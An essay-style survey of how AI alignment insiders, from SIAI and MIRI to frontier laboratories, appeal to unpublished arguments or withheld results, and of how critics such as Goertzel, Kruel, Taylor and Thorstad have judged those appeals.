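# Appeals to Unpublished Arguments and Results in Disputes over AI Alignment

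## What it means to appeal to an unpublished argument or result

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems, including systems much more capable than people, pursue the goals their makers intend. Some of the field's best-known claims concern machines nobody has built yet, so they rest on long chains of argument or on experiments with weaker systems. People outside the field dispute many of these claims. Insiders usually respond by citing a paper, but sometimes they say instead that the full reasoning has never been published, or that results inside their organisation already show the critic is wrong.

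An appeal to unpublished evidence is a reply to a critic that relies on an argument or result the critic cannot see. Someone makes this appeal when they ask the critic to change their mind because of the hidden material, so a company that merely keeps its research secret is not making one.

Insiders have different reasons for not showing what they have, and the reason affects what an outsider can sensibly ask for next. Four cases are easy to confuse:

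1. *An unwritten argument.* The reasoning lives in people's heads, in conversations and in scattered notes. Nobody has set it down in a form that a stranger could check.
2. *An argument withheld as hazardous.* A text exists, and its holders think that publishing it would help someone do harm.
3. *A result withheld for commercial or security reasons.* An organisation has run the experiment and believes that publication would help its competitors, or people who want to attack or steal its systems.
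4. *A result not yet ready for print.* The work is under way, and the researchers mean to publish once they have checked it.

If an argument has never been written down, there is no text to share, even in confidence, and the insiders themselves may not know whether it holds up, since steps that sound fine in conversation often fail on paper. A text withheld because it is hazardous could still be shown to a trusted reader. A company that withholds a result for commercial reasons may profit both from the secrecy and from being believed, so its account deserves closer scrutiny. If the work is unfinished, a critic can ask when it will be ready and wait. In practice these cases overlap, and one policy can cover several of them, as did MIRI's 2018 policy of keeping results internal by default.

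An information hazard is a risk of harm that comes from the spread of true information. For example, a working recipe for a nerve agent is dangerous because it is correct. In alignment, the worry is usually that an explanation of how to make an advanced AI safe, or of exactly how it would go wrong, might also teach readers how to build one.

### The parties

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) until 2013. Its best-known researcher is Eliezer Yudkowsky. In a book it published, MIRI (2013) described him as the foremost researcher on "Friendly AI" (AI whose goals are reliably good for human beings) and on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly redesigns itself to become more capable. In 2010, outsiders who wanted to know the institute's views had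 to rely mostly on blogs. GiveWell, a charity evaluator whose readers kept asking about SIAI, published a post called *Singularity Summit* (2010). Its writer knew about the issue only from reading two blogs, LessWrong and Overcoming Bias, and from speaking with the institute's president, Michael Vassar.

The frontier laboratories are the companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They tend to appeal to unpublished results more than to unpublished arguments, because they can run experiments that nobody else can, including experiments on models they have not released.

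The critics are a more mixed group. Many are academics, who work in a system where claims earn attention by being published with supporting arguments or evidence. Others are AI developers with their own projects, or people deciding where to give money. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), for example, GiveWell explained why it did not plan to recommend the institute to donors. Outsiders also make mistakes because they lack inside knowledge. In a 2014 note added to *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), one critic conceded that his post had relied on a "somewhat unrepresentative picture" of SIAI, though he still thought its concerns legitimate.

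### Evidence and testimony about evidence

Evidence here means something a critic can examine, such as a proof, a dataset, or the code of an experiment. Testimony about evidence is a person's statement that such evidence exists and supports a certain conclusion. Testimony is worth something, and almost everyone relies on it for their beliefs about the age of the Earth. But the listener has to judge the speaker as well as the claim, including whether she understood what she saw and whether she would have said the same if the result had come out the other way.

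Publishing an argument reduces the need for trust more than publishing a result does. Once readers have an argument's premises and steps, they can assess it regardless of who wrote it. With a published experiment, they still have to trust that the researchers did what they describe, at least until someone repeats it. So an insider who appeals to an unpublished argument is asking for trust that publication would make almost unnecessary.

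In the conversation recorded in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell asked Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a supporter of SIAI, whether the institute had produced specific papers or tools likely to help make AI friendly. Tallinn replied that he knew little of its research output and that he thought its main contribution was pointing out the problem at all. He then quoted Moshe Looks, the lead developer of general AI at Google, who had told a conference in Oxford that AI developers ought to listen to Yudkowsky. Karnofsky learned from this secondhand testimony that a well-placed developer found Yudkowsky persuasive, but he still had no premise to check.

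### Goertzel's request, October 2010

The first well-documented dispute of this kind began on 29 October 2010, when the AI researcher Ben Goertzel published *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. Goertzel was working on OpenCog, an open-source project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's. After he blogged about the project, commenters sympathetic to the institute told him he might be about to kill everyone.

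He had held the title of Director of Research at SIAI and was still one of its advisors, and SIAI and his own company had provided OpenCog's first funding in 2008. He had also at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject. He was therefore barely an outside critic, and this makes his complaint stronger, because a reader with fewer connections was unlikely to find what he had missed.

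He disputed what he called the Scary Idea, which holds that anyone who moves toward advanced AGI without a provably safe design, or something close to one, is highly likely to cause the involuntary end of the human race. He accepted milder claims, writing that AGI carried significant risks and could in the worst case wipe out humanity. But he had found no clear logical argument for the Scary Idea "laid out anywhere". He asked anyone who knew of one to send him the link, and promised to revise his post if one turned up.

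Meanwhile he rebuilt the argument himself, from discussions and from what was online. It had four premises:

1. A mind picked at random from the space of all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could soon drift into having little respect for them.
3. Once an AGI reaches a certain level, a "hard takeoff" is fairly likely: it improves itself over and over, its intelligence grows enormously, and people have little hope of stopping it.
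4. A hard takeoff that starts from anything other than a provably Friendly design will very probably produce a system that does not respect humans' right to exist.

Goertzel agreed that the conclusion made sense if one accepted the premises. He found the first premise reasonably plausible. He doubted the second, because human values have been changing for millennia and seemed robust to him. On the third, he thought a hard takeoff was possible, but very unlikely until some AGI had plainly shown the general intelligence of a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that point to be fairly gradual. He had no strong sense of how likely the fourth was. His general objection was that showing that something scary is possible is very different from showing that it is likely.

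This left Goertzel in an awkward position. A critic who has to write out the argument he is attacking can never be sure he has the right one, and its holders can always tell him that he does not. Goertzel seems to have been aware of this. He remarked that GOLEM, a theoretical AGI design of his that would need far too much computation to build, was closer to provably Friendly AI than anything SIAI's researchers had come up with, then corrected himself to say that it was at least closer than anything they had made public.

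### Kruel's request and the answers

Three days later Alexander Kruel, who posted on LessWrong as XiXiDu, turned the complaint into a specific request. Kruel was not an AI researcher, and he said he lacked the education to do the analysis himself. He had already asked, in *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* (2010), whether people expected him to "just believe Eliezer Yudkowsky". In *What I would like the SIAI to publish* (2010), he asked SIAI, or anyone else convinced of the Scary Idea, to write down the decision procedure that had led them to make Friendly AI their top priority. He wanted it to be concise and mathematical, and to include their subjective probabilities and the steps that had led them to those numbers rather than others.

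The paper he had in mind would compare AI with other risks of human extinction and assess the downsides of slowing AI research. It would compare gradual and sudden AI development, and address whether a superhuman intelligence would be dangerous without some enabling technology such as advanced nanotechnology. It would also account for the disagreement of most AI scientists and of people who knew SIAI's views well, such as the economist Robin Hanson. He cited as models Hanson's estimate of the odds that we live in a simulation and work by the economists Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok on the value of deflecting asteroids.

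In the discussion that followed, he made the request easier to meet. He wanted formulas with variables, so that readers could put in their own values and see the results, and he did not need probabilities that would survive academic peer review. This illustrates the practical difference between evidence and testimony. A probability announced by SIAI is only as reliable as SIAI's judgement, but even someone who thinks that judgement is poor can use a formula with open variables.

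One commenter, who referred to "your and our purposes" and so was apparently speaking for the institute, gave a professional opinion that such a paper "wouldn't be useful" and invited Kruel to attempt it himself. The commenter cited long experience and a psychological model of human rationality but did not describe the model, so the case against publishing an argument itself relied on an unpublished model. Another said they were busy but promised to try to write up some "motivating Fermi calculations" (rough order-of-magnitude estimates) if time allowed. A third thought Kruel would be disappointed because the probabilities had no mathematical basis. This commenter said that people had used intuition because there were no data, and that publishing such rough figures would only give opponents something to attack.

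Other supporters denied that anything was missing. One said that Yudkowsky's blog posts and his debate with Hanson had repeatedly addressed every item on the list except the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations. Kruel replied that nobody could send AI researchers to read hundreds of posts, and that if the answer was there, it was buried. Another commenter, who had no tie to SIAI, wrote out the argument on the spot and attributed most people's rejection of it to cognitive bias. Goertzel found this explanation ironic because Hanson had written about bias for years and still did not accept the conclusion.

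Goertzel also described how his conversations with SIAI people usually went. He would ask why an AGI without a provably Friendly design would kill everyone, and they would tell him that the argument was complex and that he should read LessWrong. When he said he had and asked for a formal, systematic version, they would reply that nobody who knew the argument well had found the time to write one. This is one side's account, simplified for effect, but the commenter who was too busy gave much the same answer.

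### Which case it was

This argument was only half written. Its premises were public, though scattered, but nobody had written the step from "this could happen" to "this is highly likely", with weights on the premises and a way of combining them. None of the replies described above cited danger or commercial secrecy as a reason for leaving it out, and danger would have been a poor reason. Goertzel noted that a person who fully accepted the Scary Idea should not publish papers on how to build AGI, which might justify keeping a design private. It is much harder to justify withholding the case that AGI is dangerous on those grounds, when the premises were already on a public blog.

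Goertzel did not expect that writing the argument out would settle the dispute. In reply to Kruel, he predicted that a formal version would leave the probability of the conclusion spread so widely that it supported neither the Scary Idea nor complacency about AGI. Luke Muehlhauser, SIAI's executive director, later suggested a more basic source of disagreement. At the start of *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), he listed much that they agreed on, including that AGI was likely this century and might be an existential risk, but he suspected that they differed over how to reason about the world. If he was right, a written argument might not have changed Goertzel's mind, but it would have shown them both which step they disagreed on.

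An outsider who meets an appeal to an unpublished argument or result needs to find out whether the hidden material exists and whether it is any good. In 2010 it existed in part: there were premises and intuitions, and someone had promised calculations. Nobody could tell whether it was any good, perhaps not even the people who believed it, because nobody had written down the step in doubt.

Another question is whether the unpublished argument bears on the claim in dispute. It can be sound and still support something weaker than what the critic denied. Several of SIAI's defenders shifted to weaker claims as the discussion went on. One told Goertzel that he had misunderstood the claim, which was merely that disaster was possible and that good engineers plan for the worst. Another argued that research on Friendly AI was urgent so long as a hard takeoff had a probability above 2 percent or so.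 Goertzel had already granted that disaster was possible, so even a flawless unpublished proof of the 2 percent figure would not have answered his objection.

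## The case for withholding and for asking some trust

In 2010, the SIAI supporters who had not written out their argument mostly said they lacked the time or doubted that writing it would help. In November 2018, MIRI made withholding its policy and explained why in a strategy post published under the name of its executive director, Nate Soares, who had written part of it and endorsed the rest. Under this "nondisclosed-by-default" policy, MIRI would keep most of its results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety (Soares, 2018).

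MIRI's move away from open publication was unusual in a field where researchers routinely put papers online before peer review. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* called MIRI the first organisation to stop publishing all its findings openly. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, told the outlet that the move was useful, at least because others would learn how it turned out.

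### What MIRI withheld, and why

Soares called the aim of the research "deconfusion", by which he meant learning to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. His example was infinity. A ten-year-old who wonders how 8 plus infinity can still be infinity is confused in much the same way as the best mathematicians of 1700 were, and later mathematicians developed concepts that cleared up the confusion for everyone. MIRI hoped to do the same for ideas such as "optimisation" and "aiming" an AI at a task. It was looking for new foundations for optimisation that would be easier to understand and control than gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. Soares described these themes but not the technical details of the work, which MIRI largely abandoned two years later.

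He gave five reasons for the policy:

1. MIRI was in a hurry to reduce existential risk.
2. Half-confused thoughts would not be of much use to a wider audience.
3. Researchers would reach the important insights sooner if they did not have to write explanations or justify their intuitions to outsiders.
4. Insights about alignment might help people build more capable AI, and researchers thought more freely when they did not have to worry about this.
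5. Even when the worry turned out to be silly, it helped to let researchers share an idea with colleagues first and decide later whether it was safe to release.

Soares illustrated the point about half-confused thoughts with the example of Michael Faraday, whose intuitions about electromagnetism filled hundreds of pages of laboratory notes before James Clerk Maxwell condensed them into a few equations. Most scientists could skip the notes and wait for Maxwell's equations. Soares said that MIRI's research was at Faraday's stage at best, and that most of it was in a sense "a form of rambling".

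He expected the policy to have significant drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers and get feedback from scientists elsewhere, and prospective donors would find it harder to tell whether its work deserved support. Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018) linked to the post from LessWrong, where commenters raised other drawbacks. Ben Pace thought the policy sensible for a group wholly focused on research, but very bad for building a field. Another commenter, who was planning a dissertation on related problems, expected to be frustrated at duplicating insights that MIRI already had, but accepted that MIRI might be right to withhold them.

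In the same discussion, Donald Hobson suggested that if formal papers took too long to write, MIRI could post rough notes once it was confident they were safe, because dedicated readers would work through any scraps. His suggestion separates two reasons for withholding that the policy had combined, lack of time and danger. Lack of time is a good reason not to polish a text, but posting an unpolished one takes little effort. So for material that is already written, the case for withholding depends mostly on danger.

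### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

Soares explained the danger by comparing two pieces of mathematics. An ordinary computer calculation returns a single number, with a rounding error that the user does not see. Interval arithmetic takes a lower and an upper bound and returns a lower and an upper bound. Given a number between 3.9 and 4.1, for instance, it might report that the square root lies between 1.97 and 2.03. Working out how to do this takes careful thought, and it makes no calculation faster. People use it only to be sure that the error is no larger than they assumed. If insights about alignment are like this, they carry no risk of speeding up AI, and Soares said that MIRI should then spread them as widely as possible.

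Probability and statistics were central to the discovery of machine learning, and researchers still use them to think about their algorithms. This is true even though probability theory alone cannot tell a picture of a cat from other pictures, and a programmer can build a neural network that does so without thinking much about probability. If a theory of how to make AI alignable played a similar role, publishing it might also show people how to build more powerful systems, including ones they could not control.

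Soares did not claim to know which comparison was right. He argued that nobody can tell in advance what an insight of this kind will lead to, that finding out can take years, and that the cautious response is to delay release, possibly for a very long time.

He also conceded that this worry matters less if AGI is close. If deep learning was already on the brink of AGI in 2018, MIRI's ideas would have had no time to influence how capable AI became. His appeal to haste, by contrast, is strongest when little time is left. MIRI was uncertain about timing, so it could consistently hold both reasons, but an outsider should not give both full weight.

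MIRI researchers have reported that they think more freely in private. Soares wrote that many of them, himself included, flinched away from ideas when they had not yet thought through how those ideas might affect AI capabilities. MIRI then tried "closed" rooms and retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would get out except perhaps after a long and irritating approval process. The researchers said their brainstorming ranged further there.

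This is weak evidence that the policy produced better research, because it consists of what participants said about their own thinking, and Soares did not compare the ideas that came out of open and closed discussions. The effect itself is believable, though, and not unique to MIRI. In the discussion under Bensinger's post, David Manheim described a similar problem in biosecurity, where people avoid talking publicly about how to prevent certain threats in case they give someone the idea. He agreed that keeping what one thinks about separate from what one discusses has a real downside.

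### Tied hands

Soares could explain why MIRI was keeping quiet. In 2019, replies to an essay by Jessica Taylor argued that people sometimes can't even give their reasons for secrecy. Her essay had criticised the habit of discussing AI strategy in private.

One of them, who had no connection with MIRI or any other AI safety organisation, imagined a researcher called Alice who believes that a topic is dangerous to discuss. Her reasons may make sense only to someone who understands the topic, in which case she cannot explain why she is withholding the information without revealing it. An outsider cannot confirm anything she says. If he did not trust her much to begin with, he will probably decide that she is rationalising, or lying to gain status.

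If outsiders make a habit of this, an Alice who is honest and correct must either reveal something harmful or accept undeserved damage to her reputation. The commenter also worried about her research, because someone who expects to have to explain her silences may start to avoid topics that would require them.

A MIRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, described a less extreme version. Someone might have five reasons for keeping a discussion private but be able to state only three. Readers will then judge the case as if those three were all the reasons. Saying only that the reasons, taken together, weigh against talking might mislead them less.

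If people who see danger in a topic write less about it than people who see none, the public debate will overrepresent the views of those who see none. A reader who gives unpublished arguments no weight will share that bias, even if everyone who publishes is honest. A fair outsider should therefore allow for some arguments he has not seen, though this does not tell him whether a particular person who claims to have one really does.

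The MIRI employee compared the situation with the early days of nuclear weapons. Whether a bomb was possible was a technical question on which some scientists had private information, including intuitions from their own work. Open discussion would have had drawbacks, so secrecy was sensible. Similarly, someone might expect AGI soon because technology X and technology Y fit together neatly, and announcing this would invite readers to combine them. The employee admitted that silence also has a drawback, because others may have already tried the combination and found that it fails, and private conversations are less likely to reveal this.

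This comparison supports keeping quiet better than it supports appealing to hidden evidence. A physicist who told a sceptic that he had secret reasons for thinking the bomb possible would have revealed that there was something to find. In the employee's example of the Space Shuttle, the United States justified the Shuttle by savings that did not add up, so the Soviets inferred a secret use and built a copy to be ready for it. There was no secret use, but if there had been one, they might well have found it by asking what the Americans knew. Anyone who sincerely fears the spread of an idea therefore has a reason not to mention it in an argument at all.

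Another participant pointed out that forecasts about AI are often wrong, and that disclosing the reasoning behind a forecast does less harm the more likely the forecast is to be wrong. The MIRI employee mostly agreed. So an insider who stays silent for fear of speeding up AI is assuming that the hidden reasoning is probably sound, which is usually what the critic doubts.

Alice's predicament is also probably rare in its full form. Soares explained a danger using interval arithmetic and probability theory without revealing anything about MIRI's research.

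### Scientists who take each other's word

Insiders can also point out that scientists routinely accept claims they cannot check. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argued that a person can have good reasons to believe something without having any evidence for it. On his view, if B has good reasons to think that A has good reasons to believe a claim, then B has good reasons to believe it too, even if B could not follow A's reasoning.

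His main example was a particle physics paper with 99 authors. The team spent about 50 person-years on equipment and perhaps another 50 on collecting data. They then measured 300,000 events to isolate 47 of the kind they wanted. One group spent about 60 person-years analysing roughly a third of the data. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues had reached a given number in the paper, and no single person could have done the experiment. If nobody may believe what they have not checked themselves, nobody was entitled to believe this result, including the people who produced it.

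Hardwig concluded that laypeople may raise objections but must let experts judge them, and may have to accept that an objection fails even though it still seems right to them. An insider who tells a critic that unpublished work has dealt with his objection is asking for similar deference.

In a second paper, from 1991, Hardwig asked when such trust is rational. According to Rolin, in *Trust in Science*, he answered that it depends on whether the person giving the testimony is honest, competent, conscientious and able to judge the limits of her own knowledge. Incentives and penalties help, but Hardwig thought that they could never replace good character, because there are no "people-proof" institutions. Levy, in *In trust we trust*, considers hoax submissions to journals and a faked identity on social media. He argues that such betrayals should not make us less trusting in academic settings,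 because we depend on trust to acquire knowledge.

This gives insiders some support, but less than they need. Hardwig accepted that a layperson may refuse to defer to an expert who has an interest in the outcome, is acting in bad faith or is giving in to pressure from colleagues. He added that these faults matter less among peers, because peers can test one another's arguments and will find the faults. Peers lose this protection when the evidence is unpublished. Goertzel had worked on AGI for years and could have assessed a written argument, but without one he was in the same position as a layperson.

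The physicists' situation was also different. They divided the work, but the authors then met to argue over how they had analysed the data. Rolin cites Susann Wagenknecht, who studied scientific teams and found that scientists rarely rely on a colleague's word alone. They ask questions and check whether the answers fit what they already know.

It is also hard to say who counts as an expert. Hardwig's argument applies where long inquiry helps to settle the question. Particle physicists have many past measurements to show that theirs does. Nobody had a comparable record of predicting what superhuman AI would do, and people who had thought about it for years disagreed. Hardwig advised a layperson faced with divided experts to suspend belief, or to admit that any belief he adopted had no rational basis.

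Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, distinguishes trusting a scientist from relying on her. Someone who trusts her assumes that she has good reasons for what she reports and so, other things being equal, believes it. Someone who relies on her assumes only that she is capable of having good reasons and is trying to have them, and so believes that what she says might be true. In Machery's example, a lost hiker asks the way from someone who isn't sure, follows the directions, and asks again on meeting somebody else. Reliance is more modest than trust and suits the outsider better, because an outsider can rely on a competent and sincere insider without conceding the dispute.

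### Flaws that nobody has fixed yet

Frontier laboratories have a more concrete reason for withholding some results. When Anthropic described the hacking abilities of its model Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, it wrote that over 99 percent of the software flaws it had found were still unpatched, and that disclosing details would be "irresponsible". It was following the practice of coordinated disclosure, in which security researchers report a flaw privately to the software's maintainer and hold back the details while the maintainer works on a fix.

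The danger here continues after the release of a fix. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), most cyberattacks use known flaws that companies have not yet patched, often because their staff have to test the patch first or take systems offline to install it. Mythos turned 18 security patches for the Firefox browser into 8 working exploits. Anthropic put the cost of each Windows exploit at roughly $2,000. Axios also reported that some open-source models were already finding bugs at a similar level, so withholding details may delay attackers less than it appears to, since they can look for the same flaws themselves.

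Anthropic has a much better case than MIRI for asking to be believed, because it can publish the details once users have installed the fix, and anyone can then check them. Until then, the maintainers have seen the flaws in their own software and can say whether they are real. Anthropic also described some of the 1 percent of flaws it was free to discuss, although quickly fixed flaws may not be typical of the rest.

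Security justifies withholding only what an attacker could use. It does not justify withholding an experiment on whether a model pursues the goals its makers intended, unless publishing that experiment would also help someone do harm. If a critic disputes a laboratory's claims about alignment and the laboratory cites security to withhold a result, it needs to show that the security concern applies to that result.

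### Whether a reason for silence is a reason for belief

An outsider can infer very little about the quality of MIRI's research from the policy, because most of Soares's reasons for it would have applied just as well if the research had been going badly. A group that is getting nowhere can also be in a hurry and have half-formed ideas of little use to others, and it has at least as much reason to avoid explaining itself. By Soares's own account, sharing ideas internally before vetting them is useful even when the fears about them are silly. Only the worry about capabilities depends much on the content of the ideas, and MIRI had that worry about insights it had not yet reached.

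Soares acknowledged that he was trying to convey what he believed but not necessarily why, and that he was not offering an argument that would lead any rational person to the same strategy. He addressed much of the post to possible recruits, telling them that he had solved the original version of a problem on MIRI's public research agenda and that a paper would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually". This is a claim about an unpublished result, but he was not using it to answer a critic. Soares never claimed that the policy could win an argument, so someone who cites it for that purpose is going beyond what he said.

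When an organisation says it has important results but publishes none, the obvious explanation is that the results are poor or do not exist. A credible reason for withholding them weakens that suspicion, and an outsider can return to roughly the opinion he held before he noticed the silence. He needs other evidence to think any better of the hidden work.

MIRI's published research is some evidence of what its unpublished work is like. Soares said that people who were not excited by its earlier work, such as logical induction (a way of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements), would probably not be excited by the new work either. A reader who admires the earlier papers can reasonably expect the new work to be of similar quality. However, the papers are evidence of mathematical ability, and much weaker evidence of whether MIRI's forecasts are right.

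An outsider can also consider that MIRI's policy made it harder to attract donors and recruits. An organisation that accepts this probably believes its own reasons, although Soares noted that money had become less of a constraint by then. This is evidence of honesty, one of the four qualities on Hardwig's list. But the policy makes it harder to maintain another, the ability to judge the limits of one's own knowledge. Soares counted the loss of outside feedback among the policy's drawbacks, and freedom from having to justify one's intuitions among its benefits. Researchers who work this way may well have more ideas, but they have fewer chances to find out that an idea is wrong, so their confidence in it gives an outsider less reason to believe it.

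## The case for giving unpublished evidence no weight

Some critics would give the insiders' confidence no weight at all. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, put this case bluntly in July 2019 in an essay called *The AI Timelines Scam*. ("Timelines" are forecasts of when AGI will arrive.) She described an AI organisation, which she did not name, that made three claims:

1. AGI will probably arrive within the next 20 years.
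2. Many of the reasons for believing this are secret.
3. They are secret because people who learned them could build AGI sooner.

The colleague Taylor was talking to called this a very good lie because nobody could disprove it, and Taylor thought he had immediately identified the most likely explanation. The claims are hard to challenge because a critic has never seen the reasons he is doubting and, according to the claims, asking to see them means asking the organisation to bring the danger closer. The third claim also makes the first sound more plausible, because reasons that could help someone build AGI must be good ones.

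### Taylor's evidence and the replies to it

Taylor argued that financial incentives bias forecasts towards early dates. A project leader who wants a lot of funding has to justify it, and an AI project is worth more if success is near. Her example was the Human Brain Project. Its founder, Henry Markram, predicted in 2009 that he could simulate a human brain within ten years, and the project later won very large sums from the European Union. She also cited a survey in which 73 percent of technology executives expected the "singularity", a runaway growth in machine intelligence, within ten years. She took this as a sign that the distortion extended well beyond a few organisations.

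Taylor's other evidence was the way AI researchers treated critics. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, had long argued that deep learning could not reason. On Twitter he quoted Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, as saying that the method needed extending to handle reasoning and causality, and added that he had been saying much the same since 2012. Several researchers were annoyed, and some objected that everyone already knew this. Taylor asked why so many people outside the field expected AGI so soon if everyone in it knew that deep learning could not reason.

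This part of Taylor's evidence is weak. One of the people she quoted replied that she had taken him slightly out of context. He was a friend of Marcus and more sceptical than Marcus about AGI arriving soon. Another commenter thought the annoyance was about credit, because Marcus seemed to be claiming to have said it first. Taylor added a note to the essay linking to the correction.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, made the most sustained objections. He disliked Taylor's use of "scam" for what might be honest reporting of unconsciously biased reasoning. Taylor answered that she didn't know how conscious Bernie Madoff was of lying, but she did know he ran a Ponzi scheme. She thought the same dynamics operate whether or not the people involved are aware of them.

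Alexander agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic about timelines. But most of the people he knew who expected AGI soon worked for non-profits, and many of those Taylor was criticising were professors. He also warned that a claim does not become false because unreliable people make it. Taylor said she had never argued that it did. Her point was that there were active pressures towards short timelines, and that people should take them into account.

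His best objection was that someone could write an equally persuasive essay about bias in the other direction. Another commenter began to make that case, saying that long timelines were then the dominant view among AI researchers, and that many of them worried the field would lose credibility and funding because of hype, as it had during earlier slumps known as "AI winters". Taylor accepted that there was pressure to hold mainstream opinions and said it could be added to the model, but she denied that she could have written an equally compelling essay for the opposite case. Neither of them tried to estimate which pressure was larger, and without an estimate an outsider knows only that everyone has some reason to be biased.

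Taylor also wrote that she would have published a very different essay, or none, if she had thought the technical arguments for early AGI had merit. So besides secrecy and incentives, she was relying on her own assessment of the arguments she could find. She judged them poor and concluded that the hidden ones were probably no better.

### The argument without the accusation

The case does not depend on anyone running a scam. It works even if most insiders are honest:

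1. Nobody can refute an argument that nobody has stated. A published argument that survives years of criticism has earned some credit, but a hidden one has survived only because critics could not get at it.
2. A group with weak reasons can say "we have unpublished reasons" as easily as a group with strong ones, and nobody can catch it bluffing.
3. The speaker often gains money, recruits or standing if people believe the claim, so groups with weak reasons have a motive to say it.
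4. The critic has to argue against an unknown, as Goertzel did in 2010 when he attacked his own reconstruction of the argument.

If all this is right, an appeal to unpublished evidence sounds the same whether or not the evidence exists. Statisticians would express this with a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. If a group would cite unpublished reasons just as readily for a false claim as for a true one, the ratio is 1, and the appeal should not change an outsider's opinion.

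### A risk too dangerous to describe

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, met every part of this argument when he tried to find out why some people think engineered diseases might end civilisation. He had spent three years at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, which has ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Many leading effective altruists put the chance of an existential catastrophe from biological causes by 2100 at 1 to 3.3 percent. Thorstad thought this was too high and asked them how it would happen.

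In *#18 David Thorstad*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, Thorstad said that the people he approached told him they could not explain because the details were an information hazard. He asked one very senior effective altruist why they didn't tell the CIA, and got no answer. On his blog, he adds that one of the people he approached understood why he could not believe them without a detailed argument, and accepted this.

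Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, explains that without the argument, he first collected a dozen reasons for doubt from biosecurity experts, public health experts and policymakers, then went through the arguments that effective altruists had published. These included the arguments of the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 by 2100. Ord discusses laboratory leaks, the Soviet bioweapons programme and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Thorstad replied that sceptics already accept most of these facts, and that none of them shows that anyone could make a disease capable of ending civilisation. He noted that the fossil record contains one confirmed case of a mammal species driven extinct by disease, a rat on Christmas Island.

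An insider could say that all this misses the point, because the real argument is the one Ord left out. Thorstad answers that whoever makes an extraordinary claim bears the burden of proof, so if they will not state their argument, he is entitled to go on disbelieving the claim.

This answer depends on Thorstad's judgement of what is extraordinary. He wrote that most experts were deeply sceptical of estimates like Ord's. A reader who generally admired his work objected that he had shown this only for a group of researchers at King's College, a panel that one of them had convened, and one other team. In the interview, Thorstad conceded that his whole disagreement with effective altruists was about priors, the probabilities people start from before they look at the evidence. He said that when they talk, both sides usually agree within an hour that there is not much evidence for claims such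 as existential risk from AI. He finds the claims crazy and they find them plausible, but neither side can give the other a reason. A rule about the burden of proof cannot settle this disagreement, because each side thinks the burden falls on the other.

Thorstad's better argument concerns what he calls "regression to the inscrutable". As researchers examined asteroids, supervolcanoes, climate change and nuclear war, each looked less likely to cause human extinction than people had feared. Effective altruists responded by shifting their concern toward risks that are hard to examine, such as future AI. Pierson and Gibert suggested that this might be reasonable, since the remaining risk has to come from somewhere. Gibert then asked about a reader who has checked 49 of a book's 50 sentences and found them all true. Thorstad replied that if she knows that one sentence is false, she should conclude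 that it is the one she hasn't checked. But if she has no independent reason to think that the book contains an error, the 49 true sentences are poor evidence that the fiftieth is false. He thought that existential risk was like the second case, so ruling out the familiar dangers should lower people's estimates of the total risk.

The same reasoning applies when an insider appeals to unpublished arguments after the published ones have failed. If outsiders had an independent reason to think the claim true, they could infer that the good arguments are the unpublished ones. Without such a reason, they should take the failure of the published arguments as a sign that the unpublished ones are weak too, particularly if the same people produced both.

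Thorstad also refuses to engage with arguments that exist only in outline. Some effective altruists say that if humanity survives the arrival of AGI, it can use AGI to prevent every later catastrophe. The longest statement of this idea he could find was a forum comment of one or two paragraphs, which did not give him enough "to grab on to". He did write a paper on the singularity hypothesis, because the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Chalmers had defended it at length in academic work. His standard is stricter than the case against secrecy requires, since a forum post is public and anyone can answer it. But the comment left him in much the same position as Goertzel, who had a conclusion to dispute and hardly any argument for it.

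People who work in biosecurity have noticed the difficulty as the ones withholding evidence. *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?* gives the example of stockpiling protective equipment against the worst possible pandemics. Advocates need strong arguments to justify the expense, but those arguments depend on detailed knowledge of new and dangerous pathogens, which advocates are reluctant to spread. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, writing about information hazards in biology, warned that silence also has risks, because discussions may move to unregulated forums where well-meaning people spread dangerous ideas out of ignorance.

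### Speakers with something to sell

The laboratories have commercial reasons to want people to believe them. The Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan gave a separate reason to doubt insiders in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, in December 2024, when people were arguing over whether AI progress had slowed. They thought industry leaders had a poor record of predicting AI, and cited a decade of excessive optimism about self-driving cars. They added that it would be interesting to analyse systematically all the predictions prominent insiders had made over the previous ten years.

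They accepted that insiders have information that outsiders lack, such as the performance of unreleased models. But they thought this gave insiders a lead of a few months at most, because so many companies were close to the state of the art, and that such a lead matters little for a forecast about the next three years. They also thought that outsiders overestimate what companies know, especially about safety. Insiders had long hinted that people would worry more if they knew what the companies knew, yet the whistleblowers relied mostly on the same speculation as everyone else. They also considered universities equal to companies in technical expertise.

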